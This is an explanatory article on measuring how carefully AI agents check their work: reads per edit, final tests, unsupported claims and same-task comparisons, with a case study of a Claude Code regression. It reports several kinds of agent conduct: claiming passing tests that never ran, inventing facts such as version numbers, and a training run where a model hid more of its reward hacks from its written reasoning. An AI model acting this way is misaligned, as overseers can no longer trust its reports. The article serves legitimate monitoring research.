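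Experts can still miss things they aren't looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average tumour, into scans that 24 radiologists were searching for lung tumours. Twenty didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. The radiologists' expertise made them efficient and far better than untrained observers at finding tumours, but it didn't make them good at noticing everything else.

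### Searchers who stop too soon

Looking less can also cause misses directly, and the clearest evidence comes from searches that nearly always turn up nothing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also declared bags clear more quickly as tools became rarer.

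A natural explanation is that people adjust how long they search based on their recent results. They spend a little less time on the next bag after correctly passing one as clear, and more time after an error. When targets are rare, there are few errors to slow them down, so their searches keep getting shorter.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected a simpler cause. Someone who has pressed the "clear" key dozens of times in a row may press it again before they can react to seeing a target. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect of rarity nearly vanished. But the effect persisted in harder searches with cluttered, overlapping objects, where Wolfe's group found that a correction key fixed only some of the misses. It also appears in trained professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cancer cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where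 cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of them, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the patients had cancer.

Some of this is reasonable. If only one bag in a hundred contains a tool, an ambiguous shape is more likely to be harmless than if half of them did, so a searcher trying to make as few errors as possible should call more of these shapes harmless. A larger study by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity mostly made people less willing to say "yes" and didn't reduce their ability to tell a tool from a harmless object, so they missed more tools but raised fewer false alarms. This shift becomes neglect when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with weapons and tumours, because the searcher saves seconds at the risk of a very large loss.

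Telling people about the problem or slowing them down did little. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped, and the benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare. This agrees with the Berlin experiments, where seeing a failure worked better than hearing that one was possible.

### Checks that turn into recitation

Airline pilots work from written checklists, so an observer can compare what they do with what the procedure requires. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Dismukes and Berman observed 60 ordinary airline flights from the spare seat behind the pilots and recorded 899 departures from procedure, of which 194 involved checklists and 391 involved monitoring. In one recurring type, one pilot read out an item and the other gave the correct response without looking at the relevant switch or gauge.

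A voice recording of such a checklist would sound flawless. In Dismukes and Berman's explanation, the pilot has usually set the switch a minute earlier, remembers doing so, and has found it in the right position on thousands of previous flights. The response becomes a habit triggered by the item's wording. The switch is usually in the right position, so nothing disrupts the habit.

Pilots can skip a safety check many times before it contributes to an accident. On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The crew had left on a lock that holds the aircraft's control surfaces still while it is parked. They would have discovered the mistake if they had moved the controls through their full range before take-off. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States,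 found from the aircraft's recorder that the same two pilots had skipped the complete version of that check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs, all of which were safe.

Track workers in northern England reasoned from success in the same way before a near miss close to Bessacarr in May 2015. According to Aerossurance, the team had walked back along a railway line with trains running and met no trouble, so they assumed that doing it again after lunch would be fine. Aerossurance also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. Someone who fails to perceive a risk undervalues a check because they underestimate the chance of error or the loss, while someone who tolerates it may have estimated both correctly and decided that the check wasn't worth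 the effort. Better information could help the first person but would do little for the second.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist and safety researcher, regards such shortcuts as a normal part of work. His *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off* (2009) holds that people and organisations can't be fully efficient and fully thorough at once, so they constantly trade one for the other. He lists the informal rules they use, such as not checking something because it looks fine, is normally OK, or will be checked later by somebody else. These rules get most work done on time but occasionally lead to disaster. Hollnagel complains that managers ask for both efficiency and thoroughness, then blame workers after an accident for not being thorough enough.

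The principle is a sound warning against hindsight, but it has a serious weakness as a way of detecting neglect because it is very easy to apply after the fact. If a shortcut ended badly, one can say the worker traded away too much thoroughness, and if it ended well, that the balance was right. Without a separate measure of how much thoroughness the task required, no outcome could contradict the principle. In *Safety III* (2020), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson makes the broader complaint that Hollnagel's later work caricatures how safety engineers in industries such as aviation prevent accidents.

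The trade-off between speed and accuracy also holds only for a given level of skill. A radiologist who finds the cancer in a second is both faster and more accurate than a trainee. Either of them will be less accurate when hurrying, but comparing the two would suggest that faster work is more accurate.

### Better evidence or a lower bar

Psychology has a formal model of this distinction. In the *drift-diffusion model*, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to the study of memory in 1978, a person chooses between two answers by adding up noisy evidence. The running total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person answers when it reaches either. Two quantities matter here:

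- The *drift*, *v*, is how fast the total moves on average towards the right answer. Better evidence, or more skill in reading it, raises the drift.
- The *boundary separation*, *a*, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person sets them far apart, and so demands more evidence before answering.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per square root of a unit of time, the chance of a right answer is

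P = 1 / (1 + e^(−va)),

and the average time to decide is

T = (a / 2v) × (2P − 1).

| | Drift *v* | Boundary separation *a* | Average time | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 2 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 95% |
| Hasty | 1 | 1.235 | 0.34 | 77% |
| The hasty person, made cautious | 1 | 3 | 1.36 | 95% |

A skilled person is fast because they have good evidence, whereas a hasty person is equally fast on average because they settle for little evidence. To be right as often as the skilled person, the hasty person would have to take four times as long.

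Researchers need both time and accuracy to separate the two. Rearranging the formulas gives *va* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) and *a*/*v* = 2*T* / (2*P* − 1). For the skilled person, these come to 3 and 0.75. Multiplying them gives *a*² = 2.25, so *a* is 1.5, and dividing the first by the second gives *v*² = 4, so *v* is 2. In real experiments, the measured time also includes seeing the question and pressing a key, so researchers need a third measurement, usually the spread of the response times. They also need to record many decisions to measure accuracy.

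Experiments support the interpretation of the two quantities fairly well. Asking people to hurry mostly brings their boundaries closer together, and making the question harder lowers the drift. Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon (2001) applied the model to older adults, who respond more slowly than students in many laboratory tasks. In the task studied, the older adults' evidence was about as good as the students'. They were slower largely because they set their boundaries further apart, so it would have been a mistake to read their slowness as a loss of ability.

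The separation is imperfect. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) found that telling people to hurry can also lower the drift, perhaps because people in a rush use poorer evidence. Pressure for speed could then make people decide both sooner and on worse evidence.

### What carries over to agents

The Berlin scoring method applies most directly to agents. Someone can list the facts that the agent's decision depends on for a task and the calls that would establish them, then calculate what share of those calls the agent made. In the upload example from the beginning, a short list would contain the setting's real name and a test of the new limit. The first agent established one of these and the second established neither, although both made four calls. The method also works on successful runs, which matters because the participants who checked too little were easiest to identify before anything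 had gone wrong.

People can look at something without noticing it, and an agent can similarly read a file without using its contents. The log shows that the contents reached the model, but not that they affected the decision. People can also recite a checklist response without doing the check. "Tests pass" in an agent's closing message is the same kind of recitation unless the log contains a test that ran after the last edit.

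The drift-diffusion model is useful mainly as an analogy. A more capable AI model is like a higher drift rate, and a higher effort setting is like boundaries set further apart. The equations are a poor fit for an agent's logs because they assume a steady stream of similar evidence. An agent chooses its calls, and one file may settle a question that ten others leave open. Its time also depends on the hardware and how long each command runs.

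Some of the human causes of neglect are missing in agents. An agent doesn't get bored, and it usually has no side task competing for its attention. A model's training also doesn't change between runs, so a thousand uneventful tasks won't make it careless on the next one, as a thousand clear bags might make a baggage screener. The exceptions are agents that keep notes from earlier runs, and long runs in which the model can see its own string of successes. Training could also have a similar effect. If a developer rewards a model for finishing quickly on tasks where checks seldom find anything, the model may learn to skip the checks, much as the volunteers learned to pass bags sooner.

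The remedies may not transfer either. Students who had missed one alarm watched more closely for the next. An agent that starts each run afresh has no record of an earlier mistake unless someone puts it in the prompt, and a written warning was the weaker treatment in the Berlin experiments. We can't tell from those experiments whether a warning is also weaker for a language model, which receives both warnings and experiences as text.

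A radiologist sees the whole image in peripheral vision before looking directly at any part of it, so an eye tracker undercounts what they took in. An agent has no equivalent of peripheral vision. If a fact specific to the user's system wasn't in the prompt and the agent didn't read it during the run, the agent can only have guessed it. It may know a great deal about widely used software from training, but not what a particular company named its storage volumes last week. A short run is therefore easier to excuse as expertise when the missing facts are public and stable than when they are private or recent.

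Agents are much easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can give an agent the same task from the same starting point a hundred times and the agent won't remember the earlier attempts. A participant can be caught off guard by the wrong diagnosis only once, so each of the Berlin experiments yielded only one such decision per person.

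## Reading the log for missing reads and tests

Counting the reads and tests in an agent's logs is the cheapest way to look for neglect, because most users already have logs of past runs and rerunning the agent costs money. The method also works on successful runs, some of which are careless. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a finding by Sahoo and colleagues that 10.7% of the passing runs they studied had a deficient process, such as missing verification or blind retries.

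### Sorting the calls

Every call goes into one of five groups: search, read, edit, test or other. The group depends on what the call did, not on the tool's name, because an agent can read a file with a shell command that prints some of its lines, or edit one by running a short Python script.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) sets out rules for this kind of sorting and applies them to 143,209 coding runs. In a plain command-line setup, Claude Opus 4.6 used the shell command `sed -n` for 6.9% of its reads, and Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%. A script that didn't recognise the command would show a sharp drop in reading after the upgrade, although the model had only changed how it read. Claude Code's logs are easier to sort because Opus 4.7 used the built-in tools for about nine in ten of its reads and edits there, while GPT-5.5 in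 Codex used them for none of its reads.

The rules also make mistakes. To measure them, Badertdinov and Golubev had six AI models label 500 calls, and took a label as correct if at least five of the six agreed on it. The rules matched those labels 82.4% of the time on the main type of action, but only 77.0% on the kind of file involved, such as test or non-test. Such errors mostly cancel out when you compare an agent with its own past, provided it still uses the same tools and commands. Reading fifty or so calls by hand from each period should show whether the tools and commands have changed.

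### What to count

Four measures cover most of what a log can reveal:

- *Reads per edit* is the number of read calls divided by the number of edit calls.
- *Unread edits* are edits to an existing file that the agent had not opened earlier in the run, as a share of all edits.
- *Final tests* are tests that ran after the last edit. The measure is the share of runs with an edit that contain one.
- *Unsupported claims* are statements in the closing message that no call result supports, as a share of all its factual claims.

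The two agents that tried to raise the upload limit score as follows.

| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 2 | 2 |
| Unread edits | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Final test | No | No |
| Unsupported claims | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Checking whether a result in the log supports each claim is the only one of these measures that distinguishes the agent that looked up the setting's name from the one that guessed it. It also takes the most work because a person or another model has to list the claims and find the result for each. An easier check is to search for runs where the closing message mentions passing tests but no test ran after the last edit.

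The second agent made no edits to unread files, since it opened the configuration file before changing it. But it needed to read the program file that lists the accepted names. When the right answer is known, an analyst can instead count the relevant files the agent read. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), agents trained with the paper's method viewed a file relevant to the known solution before their first edit in 74.8% of runs, more often than the baseline agents. They also ran more tests while taking fewer steps overall, so a shorter run can contain more checking.

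Repeat reads need to be counted separately from first reads. Agents in *SWE-Trail* (2026) made about 85 calls per run on one benchmark, and 16 of those reread something they had already opened. Training on a different set of example runs cut repeat reads by 1.5 per run, while the share of runs with a final check changed by less than a percentage point. An agent that rereads less can have fewer reads per edit without opening fewer files. But rereading a file right after editing it may be a real check.

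A final test should also cover the relevant behaviour. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that work on software with a visual interface, counts a recheck only if the edited version is running and the agent tries out that behaviour and sees the result before submitting. *SWE-Trail* counts any executable check after the last edit, even one that fails, and by this looser standard 81% to 87% of runs with an edit had a final check. It's better to record the result too, as *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) does by labelling passed, failed and crashed tests separately.

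### Comparing an agent with its own record

No single ratio of reads to edits is right for every agent. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same surrounding software and solved almost the same share of tasks. The agents in every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how they worked, and in 58 pairs they differed on three or more. An agent that reads less per edit than another may therefore just have a different style.

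Newer models can also read more per edit while making fewer calls. On the same 110 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 calls and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Dividing the share of reads by the share of edits gives about 2.0 reads per edit for GPT-5.4 and 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who looked only at the call counts might have suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol was skipping reads.

The best comparison is with the same agent's earlier work on similar tasks, using the same model, software and effort setting. Even then, some differences will appear by chance. To estimate their usual size, an analyst can split the earlier runs into two random halves, compare the halves on each measure, and repeat this a hundred times. Badertdinov and Golubev found that the halves differed on at least one of six measures in 30.5% of such splits, but on three or more in only 0.8%. So a change in only one measure is weak evidence,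 much weaker than a change in several at once.

When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Opus 4.8's effort in Claude Code from low to extra high, reads per edit rose only from about 1.2 to 1.6, but the share of runs in which the agent looked over the state of its work after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The end of a run is therefore the first place to look for signs that a hidden limit is making an agent hurry.

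### The Claude Code logs of early 2026

The best-known use of this method began with a complaint on GitHub in April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, wrote that Claude Code could no longer handle complex engineering. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, she added that every senior engineer on her team had noticed something similar. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying the decline began in February.

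The figures came from Ben Vanik, who published them in full in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). They cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 calls. Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse its own logs and write the report.

| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Edits without a prior read | User interruptions per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
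| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |
| March 24 to April 1 | not given | not given | 11.4 |

In the early period, the agent typically read the target file and related files, searched for other uses of the code, read the tests, and then made a precise edit. Later, it often read only the file it was editing, or edited without reading even that. One symptom was that it inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it, an easy mistake to make without seeing where the comment ends.

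Vanik blamed a drop in how much the model reasoned before acting. The report estimates that the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February, based on a data field whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning.

### Anthropic's replies

Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that one setting named in the report hides the reasoning from the user but doesn't reduce it. He wrote that logs saved with that setting lack the reasoning text, which probably influenced the analysis. His objection doesn't affect the counts of reads and edits, which come from the tool calls.

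Cherny did confirm two changes that could have reduced reasoning. One was the lower default effort in March, and the other was adaptive thinking, which from February 9 let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think.

A few hours later, Cherny examined five sessions from another user, who already had effort set to high. He found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and that it was correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. The user did so and soon reported similarly poor results, although at least one other user found that switching it off and raising the effort restored the earlier quality. Five sessions and two users' reports are too little evidence to show how much of the problem adaptive thinking caused.

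On April 23, Anthropic published the results of its investigation and named three causes: the lower default effort introduced on March 4, the bug that began discarding the model's earlier reasoning on March 26, and an instruction added to the prompt on April 16. The instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between calls and no more than 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail there. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found that the instruction lowered performance by 3% on one test. The company withdrew it on April 20.

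Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first had trouble telling them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. A test suite that scores finished tasks can easily miss a drop in how much an agent reads if most tasks still succeed. A user's logs can show the drop directly, and they cover the work the user cares about.

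### What could have caused the fall

The early figures come from a small sample. The report counts 72 unread edits in the first period and 5,028 in the third, which implies totals of about 1,160 and 14,900 edits. Chance is still a poor explanation for the gap between the two rates. Even if the early edits came in batches of 20 that were all alike, leaving only 58 independent observations, the margin of error on the 6.2% would be about 6 percentage points, and the later rate is 27 points higher. The early interruption rate is less certain because it is based on only about 15 interruptions.

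A bigger problem is that those two weeks may not have been normal. The weekly ratio was already falling within them, from 21.8 to 6.3 to 5.2. The record also starts on January 30, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the first days must come from an older model. Earlier logs might have shown what was typical, but Vanik's January logs were gone. In the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, he warned that Claude Code deletes old logs by default and advised users to keep them for a year.

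The report's count of model requests for February is almost certainly incomplete. The report gives 1,498 requests for the whole month and 119,341 for March, an eightyfold increase. But the early period alone works out to roughly 16,000 calls, which would mean more than ten calls per request. The report's estimates of wasted computing depend on the February count.

The timing also rules out Anthropic's three causes as the main explanation for this fall. Reads per edit dropped from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week. They were at 3.2 in the week before the effort change, so about three quarters of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had already happened. The March 26 bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the word limit was introduced after the logs ended.

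The effort change probably had little effect on the ratio even in March. In Badertdinov and Golubev's runs, lowering Opus 4.8 from high to medium effort cut reads per edit by only about 3%, though the comparison is rough because they used a different model and shorter tasks. Vanik also wrote on Hacker News that he was using maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If he had those settings throughout, neither change to the defaults should have affected him. He suspected an undisclosed limit on subscription plans, but the logs aren't enough to confirm that or rule it out.

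Changes in the work could explain some of the fall in March. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. In early March, he ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. New projects may need less reading per edit because there is less existing code to read. If the old work kept its late-February ratio of 3.2 and the new work needed one read per edit, the overall ratio would fall to 2.0 once the new work made up 55% of the edits, without any change in how the agent handled either kind. Calculating the ratio for each project separately would test this. The expansion wouldn't explain the mid-February drop, which came before it.

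One Hacker News commenter suggested that dozens of agents quickly adding code had left a mess that no model could work on well. Other users had seen no decline, and some credited splitting work into small steps with separate research and planning. These accounts don't contradict Vanik's, because an agent told to read first will do so.

Helper agents could make the share of unread edits misleading. Claude Code can start a second agent to explore the code and report back, and such helpers made 26% of Vanik's requests in March. If a helper reads a file and the main agent edits it, the edit looks unread in the main agent's log. In *Forcing Opus to use subagents instead of reading files itself*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes having helpers read files for the main agent, which was barred from reading them while it diagnosed problems and made plans. The user noticed no loss of quality.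 Delegation affects reads per edit less if the count includes the helpers' logs, because the reads still appear there. Vanik's report also counts a file as unread if it is missing from the agent's *recent* history, which would include a file that the agent had opened much earlier in a long session.

The interruptions depend on Vanik's judgement, since he interrupted the agent when he saw it going wrong. After March 8 he stopped running many sessions at once and went back to supervising one. A person watching one session will catch more mistakes per call than a person with ten running unattended, even if the agent makes no more of them.

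The logs are therefore good evidence that Claude gathered less information before editing in this user's work, though the sharpest drop still has no established cause. They don't show how often the missing reads led to bad edits. One could estimate that by sampling edits made with and without a prior read and comparing how often the user later reversed or corrected each kind. The logs also can't show overconfidence without a record of the model's confidence. The ratio of 2.0 proves little by itself, because Opus 4.8 averaged about 1.4 at high effort under Badertdinov and Golubev's counting rules.

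### When the reasoning is in the log

Some logs also include the model's written reasoning, which a reader can search for admissions of shortcuts. Similarly, Vanik's report cites a rise in the word "simplest" in the model's output, from 2.7 to 6.3 uses per 1,000 calls, as a sign that the model was choosing the easiest fix. A count like this can detect a change, but training can alter what a model writes about its shortcuts without stopping it from taking them.

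Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Terms associated with *reward hacking* (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but the features of solutions that usually accompany it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure made the model mention fewer of its hacks.

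Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. Google studied reward hacking, and skipped checks may behave somewhat differently. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat an agent's silence about guessing as evidence that it checked. If the agent admits to guessing in its written reasoning, it very likely guessed, but otherwise only the tool calls can show whether it looked the answer up.

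## Comparing runs on the same task

A log records how many reads and tests an agent made, but not whether they helped. The obvious way to find out is to compare the agent's successful runs with its failed ones, and such comparisons nearly always show that the failed runs are longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied three coding agents on two sets of real software bugs and found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), coding runs averaged 7.2 calls on solved tasks and 12.95 on unsolved ones. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks that involve tools, and every model made more calls when it failed.

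Failed runs are longer on average than successful ones. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* attributes this to agents finding correct fixes quickly but getting stuck in loops of editing and testing when they can't. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that developers could save computing by stopping doomed runs early. Some agents do get stuck, but these averages are poor evidence of that, or that a short run is reassuring, because a hard task tends to produce both a long run and a failure, even if the extra calls do no harm. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives the same warning about its own finding that failing attempts generated 1.1 to 3.1 times as much output as passing ones at the same stage.

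### How hard tasks distort the average

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Calls per easy task | Easy tasks solved | Calls per hard task | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 12 | 95 | 44 | 60 |
| Hasty agent | 10 | 90 | 38 | 30 |

The careful agent's 155 successes are 95 runs of 12 calls and 60 runs of 44, an average of 24 calls. Its 45 failures are 5 runs of 12 calls and 40 runs of 44, an average of 40. The hasty agent's successes average 17 calls and its failures 35. Someone who saw only these averages might decide to stop both agents at 30 calls. That cap would cut off every hard run and eliminate all 90 of the two agents' successes on hard tasks.

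But on hard tasks, each agent makes exactly as many calls when it fails as when it succeeds. Its failures are longer on average only because most of them are on hard tasks. On both kinds of task, the agent that makes more calls solves more. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

A *same-task comparison* avoids the problem by comparing successful and failed runs on one task, so that difficulty can't explain the difference. For each task *t* with both kinds of run, an analyst calculates

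Δ(t) = average calls in failed runs − average calls in successful runs,

and then averages Δ over all such tasks. In the example, treating the hard tasks as a single task, failed runs average 40.2 calls and successful runs 42.0, so Δ is −1.8. The successes are now slightly longer.

### Nineteen coding agents on the same tasks

*Beyond Resolution Rates*, by Tural Mehtiyev and Wesley Assunção, compared runs on the same task in April 2026, using 9,374 runs from 19 agents. Each agent was a combination of a model and the software around it. Almost all of the agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects.

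On average across all tasks, every agent took 14% to 112% more steps when it failed, which is the familiar result. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve.

The same-task comparison reversed the result. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved, which left 416 with both successes and failures. On those, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

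On a given coding task, a shorter run is a mild warning sign, but too weak to judge a single run by, since the failed runs were longer on roughly a third of the tasks. Runs of similar length can also be very different. Two agents using the same software attempted a one-line fix in Django, a tool for building websites. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it several times and succeeded. The agent with GPT-4 took 36 steps. It edited the code repeatedly, caused 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

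The agents' habits were a better indicator of their success than the length of their runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção correlated three habits with the share of tasks each agent solved.

| Habit | Correlation with share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on validation, such as tests | +0.50 |

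The top two rows describe almost the same habit, so they shouldn't count as separate findings. The validation figure is imprecise because there are only 19 agents. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.78.

The coding agent Trae, running a model called Doubao, was an exception. It solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that this model writes correct fixes without needing to test them. If they are right, Trae is among the best agents despite skipping nearly all testing. But their automatic rules for labelling steps may have missed the way Trae runs its tests.

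The three habits changed little from task to task. Whether the correct fix was short or long, Claude 3 Opus made its first edit immediately, and Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the OpenHands software, waited until about the tenth step. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation regardless of the size of the fix, and weak agents spent 12% to 19%. An agent with fixed habits will check too much on some tasks and too little on others.

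The size of the fix is only a rough guide to how much checking a task needs, though. Twelve of the 55 tasks that no agent solved needed no more than ten changed lines in one file, and people had rated them as fairly quick. The best agent found the right file on all twelve, but it usually fixed a symptom instead of the cause, and the fix passed the agent's own tests. More tests based on the same mistaken idea wouldn't have helped.

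### Stronger models also take more steps

Comparing different agents on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, but the successful runs still come mostly from better agents. The published solve rates imply that the seven agents that solved fewer than half of the tasks produced nearly two thirds of the failures on the 416 tasks, but only about a fifth of the successes. If weaker agents also take fewer steps, failed runs will tend to be shorter than successful ones even if the number of steps has no effect on success.

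Older models tended to be both weaker and quicker to finish. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) reports figures for four generations of Claude in SWE-agent, the software from the Django example.

| Model | Steps per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.1 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 32.7 | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.6 | 50.7% |
| Claude 4 | 64.8 | 59.0% |

Claude 4 may have solved more tasks because it looked at more, or it may write better code and also take more steps. Neither the same-task comparison nor the three correlations can separate these explanations. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that differences between agents confound their same-task result. They also found that the model matters much more than the software around it. Pairs of agents with the same recent Claude model had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, even when their software differed.

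The link between an agent's strength and the length of its runs looks weaker among current models. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested fifteen agents on scientific code and found a correlation of −0.22 between success and running time, and 0.01 between success and the amount of text generated. OpenAI's Astra solved 63.1% of the tasks in 9.4 minutes on average, and Anthropic's Fable solved 67.1% in 16.8 minutes.

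Running the same model in different software takes model strength out of the comparison. Oderinwale compared Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each step, and in Agentless, which leads it through a fixed routine of finding the fault, fixing it and testing the fix. SWE-agent took about 33 steps per task and Agentless 13. On 289 shared tasks, Agentless solved 63 that SWE-agent failed, and SWE-agent solved 15 that Agentless failed.

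The shorter runs did better here and included more reading before the first edit. Every Agentless run included at least two searches or reads before editing, compared with 36% of the SWE-agent runs. The two programs differ in many other ways, so early reading may not explain why Agentless did better. But the result shows that a routine can cut more than half of the steps and still keep the checks.

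Changing a habit is a better test of whether it matters. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) took existing runs by four models on SWE-bench Verified and repeated the tasks with a prompt that either encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The last column counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

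| Model | New prompt | Change in tasks solved, out of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 0 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | −5 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | −13 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Don't write new tests | −9 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. This is evidence against taking the +0.50 correlation to mean that telling an agent to test more helps it solve more tasks. Under the original prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks while writing new test files on only 2.4%, and Kimi solved 63.4% while writing them on 97.6%.

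These results don't show that testing is useless, because agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. The uncertainty is also substantial. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Many of the test files also did little checking. In the five models that wrote enough of them to study, the files contained more statements that print a value, which catch an error only if the agent notices it, than statements that compare a value with the right one.

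### Search agents that succeed with fewer calls

For agents that look for information, the same-task comparison gives the opposite result. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave six agents the same 830 difficult questions, search tool and collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked the key documents for each question, those with enough information to work out the answer. This let the researchers see what each agent had found and whether its answer was right.

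| Agent | Correct answers | Average share of key documents found | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

The best agent made the fewest searches and the worst made the most. The pattern also held within single questions: when some agents were right and others wrong, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average and found a share of the key documents that was 54 percentage points higher. On the 366 questions where some agents found a key document and others found none, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. So the agents could almost never answer from memory, and short searches succeeded because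 they found the evidence.

Wrong runs were about two to three times as long as right ones, and most of the extra length came after the agent had stopped finding anything new. Agents found useful documents early or not at all. GLM 5.1 found a key document within five searches on 52% of the questions, and even the slowest agent did so on 29%.

Liu and Zhu also divided the failures by whether the agent ever found a key document. Five of the six agents never found one in 52% to 64% of their failures. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had found at least one in 52% of its failures but still gave a wrong answer or none. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Kimi, but it more often failed because it lacked evidence. An agent that never finds the evidence needs better queries, while one that finds it and misuses it needs to check its answer against what it has already read.

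The two kinds of failure are not clearly separated. Finding one of three key documents counts as having found the evidence, and in 43% of gpt-oss-120b's failures in that category, it had found only some of the key documents. Other failures may be a matter of presentation, since nearly a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers closely resembled the correct one in wording.

### Why coding and search point in opposite directions

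The two results conflict only if every call counts the same. A repeated search is often a sign that the agent is lost, whereas a read or a test in a coding run is often a check. The weakest search agent, gpt-oss-120b, issued a nearly identical query immediately after the previous one in 5.0% of its moves, while GLM 5.1 almost never did. Repetition can also be a bad sign in coding runs. Oderinwale found that when SWE-agent failed on tasks that Agentless solved, it was more than twice as likely to have made five or more edits in a row as when it succeeded.

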